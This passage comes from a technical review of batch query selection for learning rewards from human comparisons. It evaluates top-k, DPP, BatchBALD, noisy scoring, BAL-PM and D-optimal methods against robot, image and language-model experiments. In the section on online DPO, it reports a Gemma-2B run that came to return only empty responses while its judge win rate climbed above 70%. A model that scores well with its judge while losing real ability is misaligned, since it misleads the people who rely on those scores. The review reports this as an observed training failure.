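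Biyik and colleagues' rule of thumb for setting ℓ assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1. Rescaling the features to that range removes the arbitrary units, but it implicitly treats the full range of each feature as equally important. That assumption is wrong for a person who cares a great deal about speed and hardly at all about heading.

A similar problem arises with neural networks. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* contrasts BatchBALD with core-set selection, which tries to cover the pool evenly according to distances in a learned representation. The network's training determines the scale of each feature, so these distances may not reflect how much the answers to different queries have in common.

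Distance is still useful despite these objections. Two queries with almost identical ψ vectors are almost the same question, and removing near-duplicates eliminates the worst failures of top-k selection. On simulated robots, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* ranks the DPP first, followed by successive elimination, boundary medoids and medoids.

### The shortlist keeps part of the top-k rule

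All four distance methods choose from a shortlist of the 200 highest-scoring queries, which is itself a top-k selection, so they still have some of top-k's overlap loss. If the best query has 200 or more near-copies in the pool, the shortlist may contain only that query and its near-copies, and no method can then choose a varied batch from it.

The passenger example is an extreme case. If a pool of 500,000 pairs is spread evenly over the seven cuts, each cut has about 71,000 copies. The 200 highest scorers are all 4–4 cuts, so every method that starts from this shortlist gets 1 bit from a batch of ten error-free answers. A batch containing all seven cuts would give 3 bits, enough to identify the value exactly. A task with several features and a continuous range of trajectories should be less extreme, but 200 queries are still only 0.04% of the pool. If the system is much less certain about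 one weight than about the others, most of the shortlisted queries will probably concern that weight.

A longer shortlist would help, and comparing the roughly two million pairs among 2,000 queries would still take little computation compared with scoring the pool. Hu and Mussmann instead reduce their pool by drawing 10,000 candidates at random in each round. A random subset loses some of the highest scorers, but it keeps queries with moderate scores that would add something new to the batch, and a method that computes the joint value can identify them. A method based on distance needs the shortlist more, because without it the batch could fill up with isolated queries that provide almost no information.

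## Experiments on simulated robots and image classification

The passenger examples used one unknown number and a hand-made pool, so they can't show how much redundancy a realistic pool contains. Bıyık and Sadigh compared batch methods on simulated robots in 2018 and again, with Anari, in 2024. Both times they drew the weights of a reward function at random and had a simulated person answer according to it. They tracked how close the learned weights came to the true ones using the alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when perpendicular.

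### The 2018 experiment

The cleanest test used an artificial system whose features were its control inputs, so random inputs spread the candidate trajectories evenly over the feature space. This kept the comparison from depending on the quirks of a particular robot. The simulated person made mistakes according to the logistic curve. Bıyık and Sadigh averaged ten runs with batches of ten. From worst to best, the methods were random selection, top-k selection, medoids, boundary medoids, successive elimination, and choosing one query at a time.

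Each of the three heuristics beat top-k selection at p < 0.05, and successive elimination beat medoids at the same level. The other differences reached only p < 0.13, which the researchers call "somewhat significant" although the usual threshold is 0.05.

Even the smaller p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. They come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods on matched runs and gives more weight to larger differences. The researchers applied it to ten runs, each measured at nine different numbers of queries. The nine measurements from each run are not independent, because a method with a lucky first batch tends to stay ahead for a while.

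The results were less clear on five more realistic tasks, where the simulated person made no mistakes. Successive elimination was ahead on Mountain Car and Tosser, but the batch methods were difficult to tell apart on Driver, Lunar Lander and Swimmer. This may be partly because the 2018 experiments scored queries by volume removal, which rates near-ties highly. Spreading a batch out helps little if many of the shortlisted queries are near-ties.

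Choosing one query at a time did poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser, although it should have an advantage over choosing any batch. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the one-at-a-time method got stuck on poor queries while searching the continuous space of trajectories. The batch methods avoided this by picking from a ready-made pool. The results on these two tasks therefore can't be used to estimate how much performance is lost by batching.

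### The 2024 experiment

In a second, much larger comparison, Biyik and colleagues replaced Mountain Car with Fetch, a robot arm that reaches for a block while avoiding an obstacle. This time they scored queries by mutual information. They drew 100 random reward functions for each of the five tasks and ran every method on all of them. Each run had six batches of ten queries, or nine batches on Lunar Lander, which has more features to learn. The pool again held 500,000 queries.

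The researchers compared methods by the area under each learning curve, which is larger when alignment rises early or ends high. This measure suits active learning, which aims to learn from few answers. It also gives one number per run, which avoids the problem with the 2018 test.

| Overall rank | Method | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPP | Successive elimination was best on Lunar Lander |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Level with simulated annealing on Driver |
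| 3 | Simulated annealing on the joint value | Behind boundary medoids on Swimmer |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | |
| 5 | Medoids | Level with top-k on Lunar Lander |
| 6 | Top-k | |

Successive elimination, simulated annealing and boundary medoids each beat top-k selection on all five tasks, and medoids beat it on four, all at p < 0.005. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the six methods form 15 pairs, which gives 75 comparisons across the five tasks, and fewer than one would be expected to reach that threshold by luck.

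The p-values don't measure how much the methods differ. With 100 matched runs, a sign test reaches p < 0.005 when one method wins 65 of them, even if every win is by a tiny margin. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that top-k selection is the worst of these six methods, but the ranking doesn't show how many questions a designer would save by switching to another.

Top-k selection probably still beats random questions on these tasks, as it did on the artificial system in 2018, but the 2024 comparison with random selection covers only the DPP method. That method learned faster than random selection on every task when progress was plotted against time.

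#### Why direct optimisation came only third

Of the six methods, only simulated annealing searched directly for the batch with the highest joint mutual information. It starts from some batch and repeatedly proposes a random change. It always accepts an improvement, and it sometimes accepts a worse batch so that it can escape from batches that no single change would improve. The probability of accepting a worse batch shrinks as the search goes on. With unlimited time, simulated annealing should find a batch at least as informative as any other method's.

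Biyik and colleagues limited the search's running time to that of the slowest other batch method, because a long search would defeat the purpose of using batches. The slowest methods took about 0.4 seconds per query longer than the fastest, which suggests that the search had around four seconds for each batch of ten. Evaluating one batch from scratch takes about two million multiplications, so the search could perhaps try a few thousand of the possible batches.

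Third place therefore reflects the search method and is little evidence about the objective. Sequential greedy selection can build a whole batch for the same objective with roughly the computation that annealing uses on 200 batches, so it would have fitted within the time limit. Neither robot paper included it, although the comparison would have shown whether distance between ψ vectors is an adequate substitute for the joint value.

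### How the test conditions affect the ranking

The 2024 design probably makes top-k selection look worse than it would with real people, partly because the simulated person never made a mistake. When people make mistakes, repeating a question has some value, so near-copies should be less wasteful. However, the 2018 test on the artificial system did include mistakes, and top-k selection was still the worst batch method, so error-free answers can't be the whole explanation for its poor results.

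The tasks also had only three to six features. With so few weights to learn, ten high-scoring queries are likely to provide much the same information. Top-k selection matched medoids only on Lunar Lander, which has six features, the most of any task. This fits the explanation, but one task is weak evidence, and top-k selection still did worse than three other methods there.

The linear reward helps the methods that rely on distance. The simulated person judged trajectories by exactly the features used to calculate ψ, so two queries with the same ψ were the same question. A real person may care about something the designer left out, such as how jerky the movement looks. Two queries with the same ψ could then be different questions, and a method that removed one of them would lose information.

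The shortlist of 200, by contrast, favors top-k selection, because it restricts every other method. With a longer shortlist, the other methods' lead might have been larger.

Alignment is also an indirect measure of success. A robot can behave correctly with somewhat wrong weights, as the car with two routes did, and a small error in an important weight can matter more than a large error in a less important one. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge criticism of the measure and report how well the learned reward predicts answers to comparisons it wasn't trained on. They used this second measure to compare the DPP method with random and one-at-a-time selection, but the ranking of the six batch methods is based on alignment.

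The user study in both papers used only successive elimination. Ten people answered 150 queries on Driver and 150 on Tosser. The learned driving became safe and sensible after about 70 queries, and the tossing looked reasonable after about 100. The learned weights also reflected individual differences, including one driver who would rather hit the other car than leave the road. The study shows that people can teach a robot with batches of ten, but not whether they would have needed more questions with top-k batches, since nobody answered one.

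### Images with many near-copies

Image classification tests redundancy more directly, because researchers can control how many copies of each image the pool contains. For the BatchBALD paper, Kirsch and colleagues created Repeated MNIST, a pool with three copies of every image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added a little random noise to each copy so that no two were identical. The network started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and received labels for ten more in each round.

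Top-k selection did worse than random selection on this pool. Its batches tend to include all three copies of an image, while a random batch of ten from tens of thousands of images almost never includes two copies of the same image.

The researchers then varied the number of copies and counted the labels each method needed to reach 90% accuracy:

| Copies of each image | Top-k | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
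| 1 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 |
| 3 | 280 | 100 |
| 5 | 300 | 100 |

The copies did not affect BatchBALD. With three copies, top-k selection needed 2.8 times as many labels, close to the factor of three in the passenger example, where every cut also had three copies. With five copies, the factor was only 3.0. Noise in the images and in the estimated scores probably kept some copies out of the batch.

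Other methods of scoring images separately were less harmful. Kirsch and colleagues also tried variation ratios, which measure how often the network's predictions disagree with its most common prediction, and the average standard deviation of its predicted probabilities. Both did about as well as random selection on Repeated MNIST, so scoring every image brought little benefit.

#### Pools without deliberate copies

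Losses are smaller on ordinary image collections. On the original MNIST, with more careful estimates of the scores, top-k selection needed a median of 120 labels to reach 90% accuracy and BatchBALD needed 90. For 95% accuracy, the medians were 250 and 200. BatchBALD with batches of ten did nearly as well as choosing one image at a time, so most of top-k selection's loss on this task was overlap loss, whereas in the passenger example the batching loss was larger.

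On EMNIST, which adds letters to the digits for 47 classes in total, top-k selection did no better than random selection, even with batches of five. It chose too few images from some classes, while BatchBALD covered the classes more evenly. On CINIC-10, a collection of 270,000 photographs, Kirsch and colleagues started with a network already trained on another data set. BatchBALD was ahead only after the first 500 labels. It reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 that top-k selection needed. All these results are medians of only six trials.

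Top-k selection beat random selection on the artificial system but not on EMNIST or Repeated MNIST, probably because random images are more informative queries than random comparisons. Nearly every labelled digit improves an untrained network, and a random batch covers most of the classes. Two trajectories made of random actions are often almost equally good, or differ in a way the model has already learned, so even one excellent comparison in a redundant batch of ten may be more useful than ten random ones. If this is right, a better pool of trajectories would make random selection harder to beat.

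### Adding noise to the scores

The BatchBALD experiments suggest that adding noise to the scores may be a simpler remedy. BatchBALD has to use the same random variations of the network for every image. For top-k selection, Kirsch and colleagues deliberately let the variations differ between images, because the noisier scores usually improved the results.

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues turned this observation into a method called stochastic batch acquisition. They treat a query's current score as a rough guide to how useful it will be after the system has learned from the rest of the batch. In their measurements on MNIST, the images that had ranked in the top 1% by score were among the least informative after about 50 new labels, because the network had already learned from similar images.

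The method takes three steps:

1. Score every candidate separately, as in top-k selection.
2. Add an independent random number to each score, or to its logarithm.
3. Take the k candidates with the highest totals.

The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues chose it mainly for mathematical convenience, because it makes the three steps equivalent to drawing k candidates by lottery without replacement. In the version they recommend for mutual information, called power acquisition, the noise goes on the logarithm of the score. A candidate with score s then has a chance of being drawn first proportional to

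s^β

where β controls the amount of noise. At β = 0 all candidates have the same chance, and as β grows the method approaches top-k selection. Another version adds the noise to the score itself, which makes the chance proportional to exp(βs). A third uses only the candidate's rank r, with a chance proportional to r^(−β), for cases where the order of the scores is more reliable than their size.

#### What the noise does to a large pool

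Suppose a pool holds 500,000 queries with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 bit, plus 200 near-copies of the best query. Top-10 selection fills its batch with near-copies. Power acquisition with β = 1 draws a near-copy in only about one batch in 125, because the other queries have a much larger combined sampling weight. Its batches average about 0.67 bits per query, compared with 0.5 for random selection. With β = 8, the average rises to 0.9 bits, and a near-copy still appears in only about one batch in 28.

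The method never checks whether two queries overlap. It avoids redundancy only because each group of near-identical queries makes up a small part of the pool, and the tradeoff is that it almost never selects the best query. If half the pool consisted of variations on one query, half or more of the batch probably would too, and a method that selects the queries jointly would do better.

The right β also depends on the pool. Late in learning, perhaps 1% of the queries would each provide 0.5 bits of information and the rest only 0.01. With β = 1, about two-thirds of the batch would come from the less informative 99%, compared with about 4% with β = 2. A reward-learning pool made from random trajectories may look like this, so the default of β = 1, which worked well on images, could be a poor choice for a robot.

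#### Results against top-k, BADGE and BatchBALD

The table shows the results of power acquisition with mutual information as the score and β = 1. BADGE is the method that clusters images by their likely effect on the network.

| Data | Batch size | Compared with top-k | Compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated MNIST | 10 | Clearly better | Better than BADGE, almost level with BatchBALD |
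| Traffic-camera images | 100 | Slightly better | Level with BADGE, much better than random |
| Effects of treatment on infants' health | 10 | Significantly better | Significantly better than random |
| Printed characters, one colour rare | 100 | Slightly better | Level with BADGE |
| Printed characters, colour linked to class | 100 | No clear difference | No clear difference from BADGE |

On Repeated MNIST, power acquisition with β = 8 and batches of ten beat BatchBALD with batches of five. BatchBALD used smaller batches because larger ones took too much computation. Smaller batches should have helped it, which makes the result more impressive. But β had been tuned, and tuning it for a new task would require using labels on trial runs. With the default β = 1, power acquisition did slightly worse than BatchBALD.

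The traffic-camera images are probably the most realistic of these pools. They contain natural duplicates because a camera often photographs the same vehicle several times. Such redundancy is common in industry, although the makers of standard benchmarks usually remove it. Top-k selection lost only a little on these images, which suggests that Repeated MNIST, where every image has copies, exaggerates the usual loss. The image tests in the table used three to five trials each, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The infant-health result is more reliable because it used 400 trials.

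Noise can also compensate for a bad score. In another test with printed characters, shapes made some of the characters unreadable. Top-k selection by the entropy of the predicted answer kept choosing these images, much as volume removal favours near-ties between trajectories. Adding noise largely fixed the problem, though BADGE still performed better. Some of the method's advantage over top-k selection may therefore come from relying less on a flawed score, and have little to do with overlap.

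### Is explicit joint scoring necessary?

Kirsch et al. (2023), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition*, the journal version of the same work, ask when computationally intensive batch methods are "pulling their weight". This is hard to answer for image classification. Adding noise recovered most of what top-k selection lost and added almost nothing to its running time. BatchBALD's remaining advantage is that it handled copies without any tuning, which matters most when a specialist has to provide each label. In the MNIST experiment, the whole process was only slightly slower with BatchBALD than with top-k selection at the same batch size, because retraining the network took most of the time.

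Other researchers have taken up the noisy method, which takes little computation. Because top-k selection may choose redundant items, *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) adds the same kind of noise to its score, which estimates how much a new label would reduce the model's error. *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (2025), which is about choosing physics simulations to run, includes the noisy method among the existing techniques that its proposal can extend.

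Saving computation is a much weaker reason to add noise to the scores when the queries are comparisons between trajectories. With batches of ten and a linear reward, choosing queries by their joint value already takes less computation than scoring the pool. Adding noise instead would save almost no time and would miss some of the best queries in a session of perhaps 60. Noise makes more sense for batches of 50 or more, where estimates of the joint value become unreliable, and for neural reward models that have no natural distance between queries. Neither of the robot papers tested noisy scores, so we can only guess how they would compare with successive elimination or the DPP on those tasks. A designer who already uses top-k selection could still try noisy scores by changing one line of code.

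## Experiments with neural reward models and language models

The simulated robots had only three to six reward weights to learn, so the system could estimate the value of each query fairly accurately. A neural reward model has millions or billions of parameters. Nobody can sample properly from a probability distribution over that many parameters, so the estimated value of each query is rough. Batches are also much larger, often between 50 and 1,000 queries.

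Rough scores make failures harder to diagnose. If active selection does no better than random choice, the scores may not identify informative queries, or the top-scoring queries may be informative but redundant. A better batch rule would help only in the second case. Many experiments compare random choice with just one combination of score and batch rule, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

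Errors in the scores are unlikely to break up clusters of near-copies as deliberate noise does. The random numbers in power acquisition are independent, but a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so if it overestimates the value of one query, it will probably overestimate the value of that query's near-copies too. Top-k selection can therefore fill a batch with near-copies of a query that is not very informative.

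### Disagreement within an ensemble

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports that choosing queries by ensemble variance, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved learning in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks, and that the results varied a lot between tasks. Gleave and Irving then tried a similar method on text.

Their data came from people who had compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. They made several copies of a language model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new final layer that outputs a reward, and trained each one on a differently weighted version of the answers. For each query, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and asked about the one with the best score, until it had 4,096 answers. One score was the variance of the ensemble's predictions, and another was how close the average prediction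 was to 50:50. A third method, Thompson sampling, picked one network at random and chose the query using its reward predictions. None of the three did significantly better than random choice over five runs.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on all the data, so that they knew the true probability of every answer. They could then check whether the networks in the ensemble disagreed most where the ensemble's predictions were worst. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three networks and at most 0.36 with 42. They suspect the networks were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained language model. Starting from that model also makes it possible to learn from few labels, so this problem is hard to avoid.

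Overlap between queries probably doesn't explain this result. Each query was the best of 16 random candidates from a pool of 92,858, and near-copies would rarely appear in the same 16, so the chosen queries should have been almost as varied as random ones. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about the quality of the scores than about top-k selection.

It also had little room to show a gain. Even after training on the whole pool, a model of this size matched human judgments on only 62% of test comparisons, with an uncertainty of three percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. A modest reduction in the number of labels needed could easily have gone unnoticed.

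### Repeated prompts in large batches

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same Reddit data but chose 320 comparisons at a time. Top-k selection by BALD, the mutual-information score, again did no better than random choice. This time the overlap was easy to see, because only about 70% of the prompts (here, Reddit posts) in a BALD batch were unique, or about 224 different posts in a batch of 320. The pool has about 14,000 distinct posts, each with several pairs of summaries. If every post had equally many pairs, a random batch would contain only about three repeats.

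Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards variety among the prompts. The score of a comparison q with prompt x is

U(q) + β·e(x)

where U is the BALD score and

e(x) = log D(x) − digamma(n(x) + 1)/d

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th nearest neighbour in the whole data set, measured in the language model's internal representation of the prompts, so it is large for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of prompts in that neighbourhood that the system has already chosen. The digamma function grows roughly like a logarithm. With the experiments' settings, β = 0.01 and d = 1, the first chosen neighbour lowers a candidate's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033.

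BAL-PM adds comparisons to the batch one at a time and updates n(x) after each addition, which takes very little computation. It leaves the BALD scores unchanged until the answers arrive. It therefore treats the prompts jointly but still scores the answers separately. If two comparisons concern different posts but both test whether people prefer longer summaries, BAL-PM doesn't account for the overlap. It also penalises a second comparison about the same post even if the two pairs of summaries differ in unrelated ways.

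#### Where the savings come from

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. The reduction on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, and BALD still did no better than random selection. On the news articles, BALD beat random selection, but BAL-PM overtook it as the number of labels grew.

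A more useful test of top-k selection compares BAL-PM with a version that lacks its prompt term, which is plain top-k selection by BALD. Both versions use scores from the same kind of model and differ only in the batch rule. The full method did better on both data sets. It also beat three methods that add random noise to the BALD scores, including power acquisition. Using only the prompt term also gave worse results than the full method, so the BALD scores did contain useful information.

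This is good evidence that the batch rule matters, but repeated prompts within a batch may not be the whole reason. BALD and random choice performed about equally on the Reddit test, so BAL-PM also saved roughly a third of the labels relative to BALD. Removing the repeats, which made up 30% of each BALD batch, would explain almost all of that saving only if they were uninformative, which they probably weren't. Labellers in this kind of data agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. If the disagreements are independent mistakes, each person is wrong on 15% to 28% of comparisons, and exactly repeating a question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand gives between half and four fifths as much information as the first answer.

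Some of the gain must then come from elsewhere. The count n(x) includes prompts from earlier batches, so BAL-PM also avoids posts queried several rounds ago. Top-k selection could avoid them too, but only if retraining on the earlier answers lowers the scores of similar comparisons enough. The prompt term may partly be compensating for scores that retraining does not lower enough. The loss from top-k selection is still much smaller here than on Repeated MNIST, since a saving of a third means it needed 1.5 times as many labels as BAL-PM, compared with 2.8 times as many as BatchBALD on Repeated MNIST.

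The practical saving would also be smaller than 33% if each new project had to tune the method. Melo and colleagues chose β, the number of neighbours and d by checking performance on a validation set of 33,083 labelled comparisons. A whole run collected about 24,000 labels, so saving a third would save about 8,000, and a project that needed thousands of extra labels for tuning could lose most of that. The noisy methods were tuned too, so the comparison is still reasonably fair. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that BAL-PM may choose meaningless prompts if they lie far from everything else in the language model's representation.

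### D-optimal selection

BAL-PM favors varied prompts. Another approach measures how much each comparison would improve the estimates of the reward weights, and in which direction. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) takes this approach from the statistical theory of experimental design. It treats the last layer of the reward network as a linear model, so each comparison again has a vector ψ. Here ψ is the difference between the two responses' features just before that layer.

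The Fisher information of a set of comparisons measures how precisely their answers would determine the weights. For this model it is the matrix

M = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢψᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first response. A comparison contributes a lot if its features differ substantially and its answer is uncertain. These two requirements often conflict. With a single feature and a weight of 1, the information is zero for two identical responses. It rises to 0.44 when the feature difference is 2.4 and the person picks the better response 92% of the time, then falls to 0.17 when the difference is 5 and the answer is almost certain.

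D-optimal selection looks for the batch with the largest determinant of M. For example, with two features and two comparisons whose possible answers are equally likely, M has 0.5 and 0 on its diagonal if both comparisons concern the first feature, so the determinant is zero. If each comparison concerns a different feature, both diagonal entries are 0.25 and the determinant is 0.0625. The criterion is closely related to the log-determinant formula for answers with Gaussian noise, but omits the identity matrix. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier batches to M.

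#### How the batch is actually chosen

Finding the best 500 comparisons among 20,000 would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They give every candidate a weight of 1, calculate how quickly the determinant would change if each weight changed, and take the candidates with the largest effects. Up to a constant, the effect of candidate i is

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢᵀM⁻¹ψᵢ

where M now covers the whole pool. This is one number per candidate, and it doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. The method starts from a joint objective but ends up as top-k selection.

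It can therefore fail by its own criterion. Suppose a pool has three kinds of comparison, each about one feature and all equally uncertain, with 100 copies of the first kind, 10 of the second and 5 of the third. Their scores are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. A batch of five then consists of all five copies of the third kind, and its determinant is zero.

Still, unlike BALD, this score offers some protection against redundant batches. In the example, copies split a fixed total score, so each of the 100 copies of the first kind scores very low, whereas BALD would give every copy the full score. D-optimal selection by this shortcut is therefore unlikely to fill a batch from a very large cluster, though it may take too many queries from a small one.

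#### Results with reward models as labellers

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods, including random choice, top-k selection by entropy and BatchBALD, on two sets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and existing reward models instead of people to judge the comparisons. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed 20,000 candidate comparisons and selected between 125 and 1,000 to be judged. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 responses to the same prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was. The two D-optimal methods did best and varied least between runs.

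Two of the comparisons help to separate the effect of the score from that of the batch rule. One of the losing methods also maximises a determinant but leaves out the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so it does not depend on the model's predictions. Its objective allows the same shortcut, so the difference in results is probably due to the score. BatchBALD, the only method of the eight that explicitly estimates the joint mutual information of a batch, performed worse than D-optimal selection, which ranks candidates separately. This is only weak evidence against joint selection, because BatchBALD's estimates are unreliable for batches this large.

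Smaller batches improved the D-optimal methods, but the other methods showed no clear trend. If overlap within the batch had been the main problem for top-k selection by entropy, batches of 125 should have done noticeably better than batches of 1,000. The entropy score was probably the larger problem, because it also favours comparisons between nearly identical responses. The entropy method gained most when the pool included comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such responses presumably differ more, so a 50:50 comparison between them is more informative.

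#### Top-k selection inside another D-optimal method

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses the determinant to choose both the comparison and the labeller. A more reliable labeller isn't always the better choice, because a very reliable labeller's answer would be too easy to predict. For a pair whose rewards differ by 1, the information from an answer follows the same curve as before, with the labeller's reliability in place of the feature difference, and peaks at a reliability of 2.4.

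The original method chooses one comparison and one labeller at a time, and updates the matrix after each answer. For their experiments, Liu and colleagues introduce a batch version that takes the K highest-scoring comparison-labeller pairs. This version can send the same comparison to several people while leaving out other useful comparisons.

This shortcut gives up an advantage of the D-optimal approach. Once the system has fixed its current estimate of the weights, the information from a comparison doesn't depend on the answer, as with Gaussian noise. The system could therefore add each chosen comparison to the matrix immediately and rescore the pool. With 20,000 candidates and 2,000 features, rescoring takes about 40 million multiplications per choice, or 20 billion for a batch of 500. A modern graphics processor can do that in seconds, so a designer who already uses a D-optimal score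 has little reason to pair it with top-k selection.

### Comparisons that are nearly tied

D-optimal selection tries to estimate all the reward weights precisely. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that this wastes labels if the aim is only to predict which response people prefer. The system doesn't need to know by how much one response is better. Its practical method scores each comparison by

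width of the uncertainty − size of the estimated reward difference

Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3, give or take 2. The first response is almost certainly better, so another answer would add little, and the score is −1. If the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the preferred response is still unknown and the score is 0.3. D-optimal selection might choose the first comparison because its uncertainty is larger. Unlike volume removal, the new score doesn't favor identical responses. They score zero because their reward difference is exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

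The new method's advantage can be large. In one example from the paper, there are d comparisons, each about a different weight. The reward difference is 1 in all but one of them, where it is a small ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an older method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs d/ε² labels, while the new one needs d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200. But half of those 200 labels go to deciding which of two almost equally good responses is better, and a mistake there would barely affect a language model trained on the reward.

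The researchers tested this method on people's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, using batches of 50 comparisons over 50 runs. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it. The method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four active methods. D-optimal selection did well early but then stalled, while choosing the comparisons closest to a predicted tie started slowly and caught up.

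This conflicts somewhat with the results of Shen and colleagues, where D-optimal selection led throughout. The researchers attribute the stalling to D-optimal selection not using the answers. Their formula does use them, through the predicted probabilities, but perhaps too weakly to matter. The two experiments also differ in that one used people's noisy answers and a fixed representation, while the other used reward models' answers and retrained the features in every round. All the methods in the 2026 experiment used batches of 50, so the differences between them mainly reflect their scoring rules.

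### Selection during online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports the least encouraging results. Oh and colleagues chose comparisons while training the language model itself with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more probable without training a separate reward model. In the online version of DPO, the current model writes the responses and a judge compares them. The judges in this study were reward models and versions of GPT-5.

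The selection method has two top-k steps. It first keeps the N prompts with the highest entropy, meaning the model's responses to them have the lowest average log-probability. From these it takes the K comparisons with the largest gap in implied reward between the two responses. A response's implied reward depends on how far training has raised its probability.

The second step is questionable under any batch rule because it prefers comparisons whose answers the model already predicts confidently. If those predictions are right, the answers carry little information. These comparisons are the opposite of the near-ties in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Shen and colleagues included selection by the largest reward gap among their eight methods, and compare it to matching a world chess champion against a beginner. D-optimal selection beat it.

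In tests of harmlessness with three language models and four judges, selection had a higher average win rate than random choice in six of the twelve comparisons and a lower one in the other six. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained model's response to the response of the same model before DPO. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice had the higher win rate for all three language models, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model also showed no consistent benefit from selection.

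#### Fewer collapses

Selection did help preserve the models' general ability. Some models trained on randomly chosen data lost much of theirs while still scoring well with the judge. In one run with Gemma-2B, the model eventually returned only empty responses, yet its win rate rose above 70%. The table shows the average change in accuracy on standard tests, in percentage points, for the cases where random selection did worst.

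| Language model and judge | Random | Two-stage selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | −11.5 ± 16.0 | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa | −5.3 ± 1.5 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |

Each average covers three runs. In the first three rows, the spread under random choice is larger than the average, which suggests that one or two runs collapsed and the others did not. With so few runs, luck could account for part of the difference. Another possible reason is that long responses usually have lower total probability, so the first step tends to keep prompts that still produce long ones. That might have delayed the point at which the model started giving empty responses.

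#### The cost of selection

A cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the model took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds with random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* treats this roughly 20-fold difference as a strong reason against selection, which it is when an automatic judge answers almost instantly. But the extra time is less than three minutes per cycle, and Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries. The delay would be easy to justify if selection reduced the number of human answers needed. The more serious objection is that selection gave no consistent gain.

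The experiment can't show why there was no gain. The researchers tested only this active method and list methods that account for diversity as future work. A more varied batch might have done better with the same scores, or the scores might have been too poor for any batch rule to help. The researchers suggest a third explanation, that fresh responses from a capable model are already varied and informative, so random choice leaves little to improve.

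### Telling a poor score from a poor batch rule

A designer can check for both problems without building a joint method. To test the score, the system can draw a small random sample for each query and pick the highest-scoring candidate, as Gleave and Irving did. This keeps overlap between queries low, so if the reward model still learns no more from them than from random queries, a more complex batch rule is unlikely to help. Each sample must be large enough for the scores to make a difference, and the test needs enough runs to detect a modest gain.

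The designer can test the batch rule by keeping the score fixed and reducing the batch size. Smaller batches reduce both the batching loss and the overlap loss, so an improvement doesn't prove that top-k selection is at fault. Comparing top-k selection with a more varied batch of the same size separates the two losses. Among the language-model experiments, those by Melo and colleagues come closest to this comparison, because they ran BALD with and without noise and with and without a term that favors varied prompts.

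Counting repeated prompts is easier still and needs no labels, but it can miss overlap. Every comparison in a batch of 320 different posts could be between a short summary and a long one. The answers would then mostly reveal how much people care about length, even though no prompt was repeated.
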